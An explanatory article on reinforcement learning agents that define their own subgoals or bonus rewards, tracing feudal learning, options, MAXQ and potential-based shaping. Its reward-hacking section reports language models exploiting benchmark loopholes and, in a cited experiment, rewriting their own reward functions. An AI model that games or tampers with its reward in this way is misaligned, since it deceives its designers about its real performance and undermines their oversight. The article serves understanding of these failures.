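# Agents that define their own intermediate rewards: promise, specification risks and reward hacking

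## Why an agent would set its own rewards, and where the gap with its designers opens

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent receives a number, called the reward, after each action and gradually changes its behaviour to collect higher rewards. Designers usually decide how to compute the reward, but some agents decide part of it themselves. They set subgoals on the way to a larger task, adjust an internal reward, write the code that computes a reward, or grade their own work. Researchers have built such agents since the early 1990s, and in 2026 many of them are language models. Letting agents set rewards is attractive because designers' rewards often arrive too late or too rarely to learn from. The danger is that an agent can do very well by its own reward and badly by the standard its designers care about.

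### Learning from reward

For a robot that cleans a house, the state is whatever matters for what happens next, such as where the robot is, how much charge it has left and which floors are dirty. Its actions are the choices open to it, like rolling forward or switching on the vacuum. A policy is a rule that gives each action a probability in each state, and learning means changing this rule. After every action, the state changes and the robot receives a reward, perhaps 1 when a room becomes clean and 0 otherwise.

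A robot that looked only to the next reward would never climb the attic stairs, because climbing earns nothing. Designers therefore train it to maximise the discounted return, which adds up all later rewards and counts distant ones for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at time t, and γ (gamma), the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives after the twentieth action is worth 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.14, at the start. With γ = 0.99, it is worth about 0.83. The value function v(s) is the average return the agent gets if it starts in state s and follows its policy. The top of the attic stairs has a high value even though standing there earns no reward, because the agent is close to the reward for a clean attic.

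A reinforcement learner estimates its own value function, but that estimate is a forecast of reward, so making it does not amount to setting its own rewards. The rewards the agent receives will correct a bad forecast, but nothing corrects the reward function in the same way. *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) contrasts the classical set-up, where the reward function is part of the environment, with an agent that picks its own goals and carries the function inside itself.

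### Sparse reward and credit assignment

A reward is sparse if nearly everything the agent does earns nothing. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, each step offers four choices, and only one sequence of choices leads to the reward. An agent that moves at random succeeds with probability (1/4)²⁰, or about once in 1.1 trillion attempts. At a thousand attempts a second, the first success would take about 35 years on average. Until then every attempt scores zero, so the agent has no basis for preferring one action to another.

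A reward at the halfway point would cut the search from 35 years to 35 minutes. Random moves would reach that point about once in a million attempts, and once the agent could reach it reliably, the second half would take about a million more. With a reward every five steps, the search would take about 4,100 attempts, or four seconds. Real tasks are easier than this one because many different sequences usually succeed, and real learners have better ways to explore than random moves. But the number of attempts needed still grows exponentially with the distance to the next reward. This is why it helps to have intermediate rewards, which come before anyone knows the final outcome. The calculation assumes that the halfway point lies on the way to the goal. If the designers do not know where that point is, the agent has to guess.

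A second drawback of a late reward is that the agent, even when it obtains the reward, must work out which of its past actions led to it. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, call this the credit assignment problem and give the example of identifying which moves in a game of Go led to the win. A single win after a long game does not distinguish the decisive move from a blunder the opponent did not exploit. Leike and colleagues want the agent to solve this problem, so that the user only has to judge outcomes. An intermediate reward makes the problem easier because the agent has fewer actions to search through for the cause.

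### Four ways to define a reward

In the most limited arrangement, the designers fix a rule of the form "1 if the agent has reached the target, 0 if it has not", and the agent chooses the target. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) surveys agents that generate their own goals and defines a goal as a pair, g = (z, R), where z is a compact description of the target and R is a function that measures progress towards it. The description may be a position in a maze, an image or a sentence such as "find a red object". In feudal reinforcement learning, a design from the early 1990s, one level of the agent chooses targets for the level below. The cleaning robot might choose the top of the attic stairs as its target. It cannot change the rule that determines whether it has arrived, but it can choose a target that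 does not help it clean the house.

An agent can also learn the parameters of a reward. The designers might choose a weighted sum of dirt collected, distance travelled and battery used, and let a second learning process find the weights. That process usually looks for weights that improve the designers' objective, the measure by which they judge the agent. Many intrinsic rewards, which the agent computes internally for things like novelty or surprise, also belong in this category. The designers write the formula, but it uses the agent's learned predictions, so what counts as surprising changes as the agent learns. Colas and colleagues distinguish such rewards from rewards for reaching self-set goals. Rewards for surprise typically help an agent explore a task with sparse reward, while self-set goals can build a repertoire of skills without any outside task.

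Writing the reward as code gives the agent more freedom, because it can also choose the reward's form. A language model reads a task description and writes a short program that computes the reward used in training. Any mistake in the program becomes part of what the trained agent works towards, though people can at least read the code.

A reward is harder to inspect when a model scores its own output, because there may be no explicit rule to read. A self-grading language model produces an answer, the model or a copy of it grades that answer, and training makes highly graded answers more likely. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out that rewards from AI judges in general inherit the judges' blind spots and linguistic biases. If the judge is a copy of the model it grades, there is even less reason to expect it to notice what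 the model missed.

### Three gaps

*Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes the task a designer wants done, the proxy objective the designer specifies, and what the system actually does. An agent that defines its own reward adds a level between the specified objective and the behaviour, where more can go wrong. This report names the three resulting gaps. The intent gap lies between what the designers intend and the objective they state. The self-definition gap lies between that objective and the self-defined reward. The pursuit gap lies between the self-defined reward and what the trained agent ends up pursuing.

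Suppose the robot works in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owners want the house clean, but cleanliness is hard to measure, so the designers state the objective as one point for each room where a floor sensor finds no dust at the end of the day. A room with dust under the rug still earns the point. This intent gap exists before the robot has learned anything, and it would exist even if the robot never set itself a reward.

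The score comes only once a day, after thousands of movements, so the robot gives itself an intermediate reward of one point for a clean attic and nothing for the other rooms, perhaps because the attic was the dustiest room in its first week. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) works through the numbers for a robot with these three rooms, though in its version a human leaves the other rooms out. Cleaning the bedroom and kitchen is worth 2 by the designers' objective and 0 by the robot's own reward, while cleaning the attic alone is worth 1 by both. The two measures therefore rank the plans in opposite orders, and a robot that improves on its own measure can go from cleaning two rooms to cleaning one.

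If the robot instead rewards itself for cleaning the attic and the bedroom but still ignores the kitchen, the reversal disappears. The kitchen may stay dirty, but no change of plan would raise the robot's score while lowering the designers'. A self-defined reward will nearly always differ from the designers' objective, but it can do so without leading the agent to a worse policy. The problem arises when the two rank a pair of policies in opposite orders.

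The robot can go wrong even with a faultless self-defined reward. Suppose that in every house where it trained, the attic was at the top of the stairs. It may have learned to climb to the top and clean whatever it finds there. In a house where the stairs lead to a nursery, it would then competently clean the nursery instead of the attic. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, and they have observed it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports on an agent that learned to collect a coin in a video game. When the experimenters moved the coin from its usual place at the end of the level, the agent still ran past obstacles to the end. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) stresses that the agent received its reward if and only if it collected the coin, so the reward was not at fault.

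A pursuit gap can also have more ordinary causes. Leike and colleagues describe a "reward-result gap" between the reward an agent receives and the reward it seems, from its behaviour, to be maximising. They trace it to overly sparse rewards, stalled training and too little exploration. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) applies its title term more narrowly, only when the system has the abilities needed to reach the intended goal but its behaviour consistently fits a different one.

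The gaps need different repairs, because a better dust sensor will not keep the robot out of the nursery and training in more varied houses will not get the dust out from under the rug. An external check, meaning evidence about performance that the agent does not produce, can expose a bad self-defined reward, but only to the extent that the check captures what the owners wanted.

### Reward hacking and reward tampering

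Reward hacking means scoring highly on the reward as specified while failing to do what the designers intended. A broader term for much the same thing is specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent raised that face by flipping the block over instead of stacking it.

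Skalse and colleagues give the idea a formal definition. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected return of a policy π under two different rewards. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

This is the general form of the attic reversal. The paper's main theorem shows that if the agent may choose any policy, including policies that mix actions at random, then every pair of rewards is hackable unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them is indifferent between all policies. Expected return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state, and different rewards give different weights. Outside those exceptions, some change of policy will therefore raise one return and lower the other. A theorem from the late 1990s shows that some bonus rewards are safe, but it covers only bonuses of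 a special form.

The theorem shows that a misleading pair of policies exists, but it does not establish whether training will move from the better policy to the worse one. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative and prove that harmless, non-trivial pairs of rewards always exist when the set of available policies is finite. They also cite a 2022 experiment in which Pan and colleagues deliberately built flawed rewards for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five.

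Wang and colleagues propose an explanation for why training so often finds bad policies. Any practical reward compresses a rich set of human wishes into a single score, so very different outputs, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, get the same score. If the fabrication is easier to produce, strong optimisation will drift towards it. The damage can come late and suddenly. Leike and colleagues reproduce a run from an Atari game in which researchers trained an agent against a frozen reward model, a network that had learned to imitate human judgements. The model's score kept climbing while the true game score plummeted, a stage usually called collapse.

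Reward tampering is interference with the process that computes the reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish it from merely gaming a reward function and divide it into two kinds. An agent can tamper with the reward function itself, as the cleaning robot would if it replaced the scoring program with one that always returned 3. It can also tamper with the function's inputs, for instance by putting tape over the dust sensor. Sweeping dust under the rug is gaming, because the sensor and the program still work as built and the robot exploits what they fail to measure.

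Researchers use these terms differently. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of hacking, and Leike and colleagues divide hacking into gaming and tampering. Separate terms are useful because a more accurate reward helps against hacking, while tampering calls for more secure software, hardware and feedback.

Tampering is harder to define for an agent that sets its own reward, since changing the reward is part of its job. Everitt and colleagues give a definition that still applies. The user assumes certain conditions under which the implemented reward will come to match the intended one, and the agent tampers if it causes those conditions to fail. By this definition, a language model that writes reward code at its designers' request is not tampering, however bad the code, but it would be if it altered the measured task score the designers use to decide whether to keep the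 code.

Published rates for either behaviour depend heavily on the set-up. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark of tool-using models in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a related model with additional reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The paper warns against combining different kinds of hacking into one figure. For tampering, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained language models on a series of increasingly gameable tasks. In fewer than 1% of trials, the models then rewrote their own reward functions, which they had not been trained to do. The training was artificial and may have no natural counterpart, but further training against gaming did not remove the behaviour.

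## The first agents that set themselves subgoals, 1990 to 2000

The first agents to choose their own subgoals worked in small simulated worlds, such as a square with one obstacle in it or a maze of 1,024 cells. In worlds this small, researchers can count the steps and find exactly where an agent's own reward leads it away from what its designers wanted. Most of these agents are single programs with at least two levels. The upper level, or manager, picks a subgoal, and the lower level, or worker, earns reward for reaching it.

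### Waypoints from a neural network

*Deep Learning* (2020), a retrospective on the neural-network research of 1990 and 1991, traces the use of gradient descent for finding subgoals to 1990. *Learning to Generate Subgoals for Action Sequences* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes such a system in detail. The system was meant to improve credit assignment. The learning methods of the day passed credit backwards one time step at a time, so they were slow when an action's consequences came much later. An agent that can already make many short trips should be able to ignore their details and work out only which ones to join together.

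The system has three neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers called weights. The first, the executor, receives a start s and a goal g and outputs the movements between them. Schmidhuber assumes it can already make many trips, though not all. The second, the evaluator, predicts whether the executor can make a given trip. Its output e(s, g) is 0 if the executor can get from s to g, 1 if it cannot, and a value in between if it would end up close to g. The third, the subgoal generator, receives the start and goal of a trip that the executor cannot make and outputs a list of waypoints.

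Training begins with arbitrary waypoints s₁ to sₙ between the start s₀ and the goal sₙ₊₁. Copies of the evaluator score every leg of the route, and the scores add up to one error:

L = ½ [e(s₀, s₁)² + e(s₁, s₂)² + … + e(sₙ, sₙ₊₁)²]

The error is zero when the executor can make every leg. Because the evaluator is a smooth function, calculus gives the direction in which a small shift of each waypoint would reduce L fastest. The generator's weights W then change by

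ΔW = −η ∂L/∂W,

where η sets the size of the step. The evaluator stays fixed in the meantime. The cycle repeats until L reaches zero or until no small change reduces it any further, in which case the search has failed.

Schmidhuber tried this on a simulated animal in a unit square with an obstacle in the middle. The executor learned from 100,000 practice trips to walk in straight lines, and an animal that hit the obstacle had to stop. The evaluator learned from a million examples, with a target of 0 if the animal ended at the goal and 1 if it ended more than 0.1 away. For trips the executor could not make, the generator then found suitable waypoints within about ten iterations. Training the executor and evaluator took 1.1 million examples, but the agent could reuse that experience for every new trip.

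The agent scores waypoints using its own predictions, so errors in the evaluator can produce bad subgoals. If the evaluator wrongly predicts that the animal can cut through a corner of the obstacle, a waypoint behind that corner gets a perfect score, and training the generator does not correct the error. Even with a perfect evaluator, L is zero for any route whose legs all work, however roundabout, so designers who wanted the shortest route would have to add a term for length.

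In their follow-up, *Planning Simple Trajectories Using Neural Subgoal Generators*, Schmidhuber and Wahnsiedler (1992) mention such a term but do not use it. Their agent had to cross a plane with circular swamps that were more costly towards the centre. They calculated the costs from a formula instead of learning them. One generator needed 20 iterations to find a satisfactory route past a single swamp, and another needed 22 for a field of many. Each waypoint belongs to two legs and so receives two corrections, which tend to pull it in different directions. Training stops where the corrections balance, which may be at a mediocre route. The method also requires a smooth cost model, which some tasks lack. After training on many trips, the waypoints that the generator proposed for new trips were often far from optimal.

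A modern re-implementation, cybertronai's *subgoal-obstacle-avoidance*, shows how a generator can score well without learning to plan for each case. The agent crosses an arena with three round obstacles, one of which always blocks the straight line to the goal. With two waypoints, it reaches the goal in 98.5% of trials on average. Without waypoints it always fails, because the worker walks straight at its target and cannot sense obstacles. But the generator has mostly learned a single detour, along the left edge and then the top, which it proposes for almost any layout. This detour does well on the cost function because the start and goal never move. It would not suit designers who wanted an agent that adapts its route to the obstacles, and they could not detect the problem from the success rate alone.

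### A hierarchy of managers

Schmidhuber's agent had to master its short trips in advance. In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton designed a system in which all levels learn at the same time. Later researchers rebuilt it with deep networks. The original system extends Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) of the return from each action a in each state s. After every step, Q-learning moves the estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

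Ordinary Q-learning uses one table for the whole maze. The feudal system divides the maze into quarters, divides each quarter into quarters, and so on down to single cells. Each region has a manager with its own table. A manager can order the level below to move north, south, east or west into the next region, or to search for the goal inside the current one. The sub-manager uses this order as part of its state when it chooses an order for the next level down. Only the lowest level moves the agent. Orders such as "south" have no meaning to a sub-manager at the start of training, and it learns what they mean only from which results the manager rewards.

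Under Dayan and Hinton's rule of "reward hiding", a manager rewards its sub-manager for carrying out an order, whether or not the order was a good one. For example, the agent might be in the north-west quarter of the maze and the goal in the south-west, but the manager has not learned this yet and orders a move east. The sub-manager earns a reward for going east, even though this takes the agent further from the goal, and earns nothing if it disobeys, goes south and happens to reach the goal. Its reward therefore ranks the two routes in the opposite order from the designers' objective, as happened with the robot that rewarded itself only for a clean attic.

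The rule lets workers learn long before the agent has found the goal. Every order is a small task with its own reward, so low-level workers can become competent at moving around the maze while the manager is still sending them to the wrong places. What they learn remains useful when the orders improve. But a worker's reward doesn't show whether an order was mistaken. Practice makes workers better at carrying out good and bad orders alike, so the agent's success depends on the manager learning which orders to give.

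The manager learns from results at its own level, but only when the levels below obeyed its order. Dayan and Hinton describe this as learning from the "honest labour" of sub-managers. If a worker told to go east went south instead and found the goal, an ordinary update would credit the order "east". The restriction prevents that error but discards much of the early experience, when workers seldom obey. The system therefore learns from the bottom up at first. Later the top levels learn quickly too, because they have few regions to distinguish.

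A second principle, information hiding, keeps the tables small. A manager receives the agent's position only at the scale of its own decisions, so a manager that chooses between quarters does not have the agent's exact cell. A worker has no access to the order its manager received from above.

Dayan and Hinton compared the feudal system with ordinary Q-learning in a 32×32 maze with a barrier, measuring the average number of steps to the goal from all possible starting points. The feudal system was slower at first because it wasted many moves on impossible orders or on searching the wrong region. Later it learned much faster than Q-learning because it could send the agent straight to a distant part of the maze instead of exploring every cell on the way. The pattern was similar when they moved the goal and both systems continued learning. In tests on mazes of different sizes, the feudal system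 overtook Q-learning earlier on more complex tasks. Dayan and Hinton made little effort to tune either system and advised caution in interpreting the learning curves.

The feudal system also learned more about the maze. Ordinary Q-learning learned a route to one goal, whereas the feudal workers could carry out large moves that the current task never needed. This extra knowledge helps if the goal may change but is wasted effort if it doesn't, and Dayan and Hinton acknowledge that the system can be very inefficient for some tasks. They also say it needs a sensible way of dividing up the world. Near the barrier, their trained agent sometimes went north where south was better, because of where the region boundaries fell. Their more serious worry is information hiding. What happens after an order may depend on details the manager cannot see, such as which side of a wall the agent is on, and this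 can make the problem insoluble at the manager's level.

### Options

A feudal manager can order a move in any direction, even when a wall blocks it. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines a course of action more generally and includes where it may start. The paper calls this an option and writes it as ⟨I, π, β⟩. The initiation set I contains the states in which the agent may start the option, the policy π chooses actions while the option runs, and β(s) is the probability that it stops on reaching state s. An option for opening a door might be available wherever there is a door, reach for the knob and turn it, and stop when the door is open.

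An agent can choose among options much as it chooses among single actions. In Q-learning, the update simply waits until the option o has finished:

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o)]

Here k is the number of steps the option took, r is the discounted task reward collected during those steps, s′ is the state where the option stopped, α is the learning rate, and the maximum is over the options o′ available next. Because r is task reward, the choice among options still depends on the designers' reward.

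Sutton and colleagues illustrated the gain with a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. They gave the agent eight ready-made options, each leading from anywhere in a room to one of its hallways. When the goal was in a hallway, planning with these options produced accurate values for every cell in two rounds of calculation, whereas with single-step actions, accurate values spread from the goal by only one cell per round. When the goal was in the middle of a room, planning with the options alone could not solve the task, because they all stop in hallways. Adding single-step actions solved it. As long as single-step actions remain available, adding options does not lower the best achievable return, but a poor set of options can slow planning.

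An option's policy can also be learned. Sutton and colleagues assign a subgoal value g(s) to each state where the option may stop, for example 1 for the intended hallway and 0 for the other exits. The option then maximises the task reward it collects on the way plus the subgoal value of the state where it stops. In principle this makes an option more sensitive to task costs than a feudal worker, since it would avoid a costly route to the hallway. Their experiment did not test this, because all its task rewards were zero.

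They assume that someone has already chosen the subgoals, and say that they do not address where subgoals should come from. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) review decades of attempts to let agents find their own subgoals and conclude that it is still unclear what makes a good one. Subgoals that fit the problem can speed up exploration and credit assignment, but badly matched ones can slow learning or rule out the best policy.

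Many of those attempts ignored the task reward while the option was learning. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show that this can slow planning. In their example, two rooms are joined by a hallway, and each step into a grey area between the start and the hallway earns −1. If an option is trained only to reach the hallway quickly, it goes straight through this area. Planning with that option was slower than planning with no options, whereas an option that also counted the penalties went around the area and made planning much faster. All the planners eventually found the best route because they could also use single-step actions.

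### Pseudo-rewards and the two-door room

In the late 1990s, researchers also began to prove what hierarchical learners would converge to. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, Dietterich notes that the feudal algorithm does not converge to any well-defined optimal policy. He offers a method, MAXQ, that does converge, though to a weak kind of optimum.

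In MAXQ a programmer divides the task into subtasks, each with a test for when it is over and a list of the actions or smaller subtasks it may use. The programmer also gives each subtask a pseudo-reward, a number for each state in which it can end. Dietterich's main example is a taxi on a five-by-five grid that must pick up a passenger and drive to a destination. Picking up and delivering the passenger are subtasks, and both use a third, which drives to a named place. MAXQ leaves the agent less freedom than the feudal system does, since the programmer writes the subgoals and their pseudo-rewards, and the agent learns how to reach the subgoals and when to pursue them.

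A worker in MAXQ maximises the task reward plus its pseudo-reward. Adding the pseudo-reward directly to the task reward, as designers do with shaping rewards, would "contaminate" the estimates at every level above. Dietterich therefore keeps two tables of value estimates for each subtask. The worker chooses actions using the table that includes the pseudo-reward, and the manager uses the one without it to estimate how much task reward the subtask will earn.

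An agent can learn a bad route even when its step rewards are accurate. Dietterich shows this with a robot that must leave a room by one of two doors to reach a goal outside. Suppose each step earns −1. The near door is 3 steps away and leaves 12 more to the goal, while the far door is 5 steps away and leaves 4. The programmer defines a single subtask, "leave the room", and gives both doors a pseudo-reward of 0. The robot then learns to use the near door, so it takes 15 steps to reach the goal instead of 9.

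| Door | Steps to the door | Steps from door to goal | Whole route | Worker's return, doors valued equally | Worker's return, doors valued by distance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 3 | 12 | 15 | −3 | −15 |
| Far | 5 | 4 | 9 | −5 | −9 |

The worker takes the near door because its reward is −3 for that door and −5 for the far one, so the robot needs 15 steps instead of 9. More training will not help, since the worker has already found the best policy for its reward. The manager's table correctly shows the total of 15 steps, but the manager can only order the robot to leave the room, not to leave by the far door.

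Dietterich calls the 15-step policy recursively optimal, meaning that each subtask's policy maximizes that subtask's own reward, given the policies of the subtasks below it. A policy is hierarchically optimal if it earns the highest return of any policy that fits the hierarchy. Here that is the 9-step route, which the hierarchy allows because the worker can walk to either door. MAXQ guarantees only recursive optimality. The problem arises because the subtask can end in more than one place, and Dietterich suggests that earlier researchers missed it because each of their subtasks had a single end state.

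Ignoring what comes next sends the robot through the wrong door, but it also lets the agent learn a worker's policy once and use it everywhere, which is a good reason to settle for the weaker guarantee. The taxi drives to a given square in the same way whether it is fetching a passenger or delivering one. The worker can also ignore irrelevant facts, such as the passenger's destination while the taxi is on its way to the pickup. Without these shortcuts, MAXQ has to store 14,000 values for the taxi task, compared with 3,000 for ordinary Q-learning, and it converges more slowly. With them, in a version of the task with unreliable steering, it reached the best hierarchical policy after about 40,000 steps, half as many as Q-learning needed to reach the same level.

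Making the pseudo-reward reflect what comes after the door fixes this. If each door's pseudo-reward is minus the number of steps left to the goal, the worker's return equals that of the whole route, and it takes the far door. The values do not have to be exact, because the worker chooses correctly whenever the near door's pseudo-reward is more than 2 below the far door's. Guesses of −10 for the near door and −7 for the far door would both be wrong but would still produce the 9-step route.

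But someone has to supply the guesses. Dietterich describes a 1995 algorithm by Dean and Lin that starts with rough values for the doors, solves the task, corrects the values and repeats. It reaches a hierarchically optimal policy, but solving the task repeatedly can take as long as solving it without a hierarchy. In practice, Dietterich gave a pseudo-reward of 0 to acceptable end states and a fixed penalty, such as −100, to the rest. That would fix the problem in the two-door room only if the programmer already knew that the near door was the wrong one.

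A badly defined subtask can do worse than lengthen the route. In one of Dietterich's examples, the subtask for the second room ends when the robot reaches the goal or, as in the first room, when it leaves. From most of the second room a door is closer than the goal, so the robot steps back into the first room, leaves it again, and keeps looping. In a larger maze, a worker told to leave a hallway would have learned to step back to the intersection it had just come from, because that was the easiest exit. Dietterich prevented this by requiring it to arrive at a different intersection. Both workers would have earned full reward for unwanted results, which makes them early examples of reward hacking inside an agent.

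### Interrupting the worker

A hierarchical agent can also lose reward by finishing a subtask that no longer makes sense. In the taxi experiment with unreliable steering, the passenger changed destination with probability 0.3 soon after the pickup. A taxi committed to its subtask kept driving to the old destination, so even the best hierarchical policy performed worse than ordinary Q-learning eventually did. Dietterich solved this by first training the agent with full commitment to its subtasks, then gradually shortening the time before control returned to the top level. Once the top level made a new choice at every step, the taxi reached optimal performance.

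Sutton and colleagues reached much the same idea with options. At each step the agent compares the value of continuing the current option with the value of switching, and switches if that is better. In one example, an object must move from position 0 and come to rest at position 2. The first option brakes it almost to a halt at position 1, and a second takes it the rest of the way. The trip takes more than 200 time steps if the agent finishes the first option, but 121 if it can interrupt it.

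Interruption would not help in the two-door room, because the manager would give the same order at every step. Where it does help, it may recover only part of the loss. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the loss caused by committing to subtasks during use from the loss caused by training the manager on the assumption that it will commit. In their small grid world, where each step gives a reward of −1, a manager trained and used with full commitment earns −12. Letting the same manager choose again at every step raises this to −11, and also training it to work that way raises it to −8. If the retrained manager has to commit, it earns −14. For two-level hierarchies, Liu and Jing prove that choosing again at every step never makes an optimally trained manager worse. With more levels the guarantee can fail, because workers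 lower down may be pursuing different rewards, and the paper gives an example in which intervening from above lowers the return.

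## When bonus rewards change the goal, from 1998

Dietterich kept each worker's pseudo-reward in a separate table so that it would not distort the manager's estimates. A simpler approach, called reward shaping, adds a bonus to the task reward itself. The agent can then learn from the bonus long before it first reaches the goal. But it learns to maximise the sum of the two rewards, and the best policy for the sum may be a bad one for the task.

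*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes training an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, the agent earned a bonus for riding towards the goal and received no penalty for riding away from it. It rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes Randløv and Alstrøm's explanation that the reward function actually rewarded this behaviour. The agent earned the bonus for about half of every circle, while it was heading towards the goal, and received no penalty for the other half.

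Klassen illustrates the same fault with a much smaller world. The bicycle can stand at four positions in a row, with the goal just beyond the fourth. Each step earns −1, except the last step into the goal, which earns 100. Rewards are not discounted, so the direct ride from the first position earns 97. To speed up learning, the designers add a bonus of 3 for every forward step between positions. A forward step now earns 2 and a backward step still earns −1, so a step forward and a step back together earn 1, and the bicycle can repeat them forever. The direct ride now earns 106, but a bicycle that first goes back and forth a thousand times earns 1,106.

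### A bonus that cancels out

A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that cannot have this effect. The designers give every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually higher for states that seem closer to success. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is the change in potential, with the new potential discounted:

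F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent trains on the task reward plus F. The theorem is that a policy is best for this sum if and only if it is best for the task reward alone. This holds for any potential, even one that is badly wrong about which states are promising.

The proof adds up the discounted bonuses along a route through states s₀, s₁, and so on to sₙ:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

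Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. These terms cancel, as in any telescoping sum, and leave γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the task never ends and the potentials stay within fixed limits, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as n grows. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and it depends only on where the agent started. The bonuses therefore shift every policy's return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

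In the bicycle example, suitable potentials for the four positions are 0, 3, 6 and 9, with 0 for the goal.

| | Task reward alone | With 3 added for each forward step | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step forward | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Step back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Forward and back | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Last step into the goal | 100 | 100 | 91 |
| Direct ride | 97 | 106 | 97 |

A forward step still earns 2 points, so the agent gets the same early encouragement as before. But a backward step now removes the bonus, so going back and forth loses 2 points, as it does under the task reward alone. The last step removes the 9 bonus points the bicycle earned on the way.

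With discounting, a loop can still earn a small positive bonus. Suppose γ is 0.99 and a two-step loop starts and ends in a state with potential −3. Each loop earns a bonus of about 0.06, and looping forever earns a discounted total of 3. But an agent that goes straight from that state to a goal with potential 0 also earns a discounted bonus of 3, so looping gives no advantage. Bahrpeyma (2026) makes this distinction in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* because people sometimes describe the theorem as ruling out any shaping reward from a loop.

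### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, may lead to a worse policy unless the designers know more about the environment. Some other bonuses are still harmless. In the bicycle example with γ = 0.99, the plain forward bonus does no harm, because the direct ride is worth about 103 and going back and forth forever between the first two positions is worth only about 51. If the goal were worth 40 instead of 100, the direct ride would be worth about 45, and going back and forth forever would be the better policy.

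Designers can check a bonus for this kind of problem if they know how much the goal is worth and how long the loops are, but an agent that makes up bonuses for a world it is still exploring usually can't. Knowing some of the task's structure does allow other safe forms of bonus. For tasks that end, Bahrpeyma describes one in which the agent may receive an exploration bonus as long as later corrections subtract all of it before the episode ends.

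### Endings and changing potentials

If a task ends, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) does not vanish, and it depends on where the agent finishes. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first gives no task reward but has a potential of 1,000, and the second gives a task reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. From a state with potential 0, the combined task and shaping reward is 1,000γ for entering the first and 100 + 10γ for entering the second. For any γ above about 0.1, the agent prefers the first, even though it gives no task reward.

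Grześ's solution is to set the potential of every final state to zero. Removing only the bonus for the last step would not be enough, because the states just before the end could have the same misleading difference in potential. The rule also covers episodes that stop after a fixed number of steps, where the state in which time runs out counts as final. The same effect was useful in the two-door room, where giving the doors different pseudo-rewards changed which one the worker preferred, as intended.

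The original theorem also assumes a fixed potential, whereas an agent that sets its own bonuses will probably revise them as it learns. Some researchers thought the potential had to settle down before the agent could. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved otherwise. The sum still telescopes if the bonus uses each state's potential at the time of the visit:

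F(s, t, s′, t′) = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrived in s and s′. Suppose a bicycle gains 6 on reaching the third position, and the potential of that position drops to 4 before the bicycle leaves. The next bonus must still subtract 6, because subtracting 4 would leave a net gain of 2. Devlin and Kudenko also tested agents with random potentials that never converged.

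Many modern agents can break this rule by accident because they learn repeatedly from stored experience. Bahrpeyma warns that the cancellation fails if the program updates the potential of the state the agent entered but keeps the old value for the state it left. Updating both restores the cancellation at that moment, but the agent then learns from a reward that keeps changing, and the theorem does not establish how well it will learn.

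### A first guess instead of a new goal

Since a potential-based bonus leaves the best policy alone, its effect must be on learning. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a note first published in 2003, identifies that effect for Q-learning. It compares a learner that receives the bonus with one that doesn't but starts with Φ(s) added to all its value estimates for state s. The first learner corrects its estimate by a fraction of

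r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

The second has the same potentials inside its estimates, so its correction is

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)],

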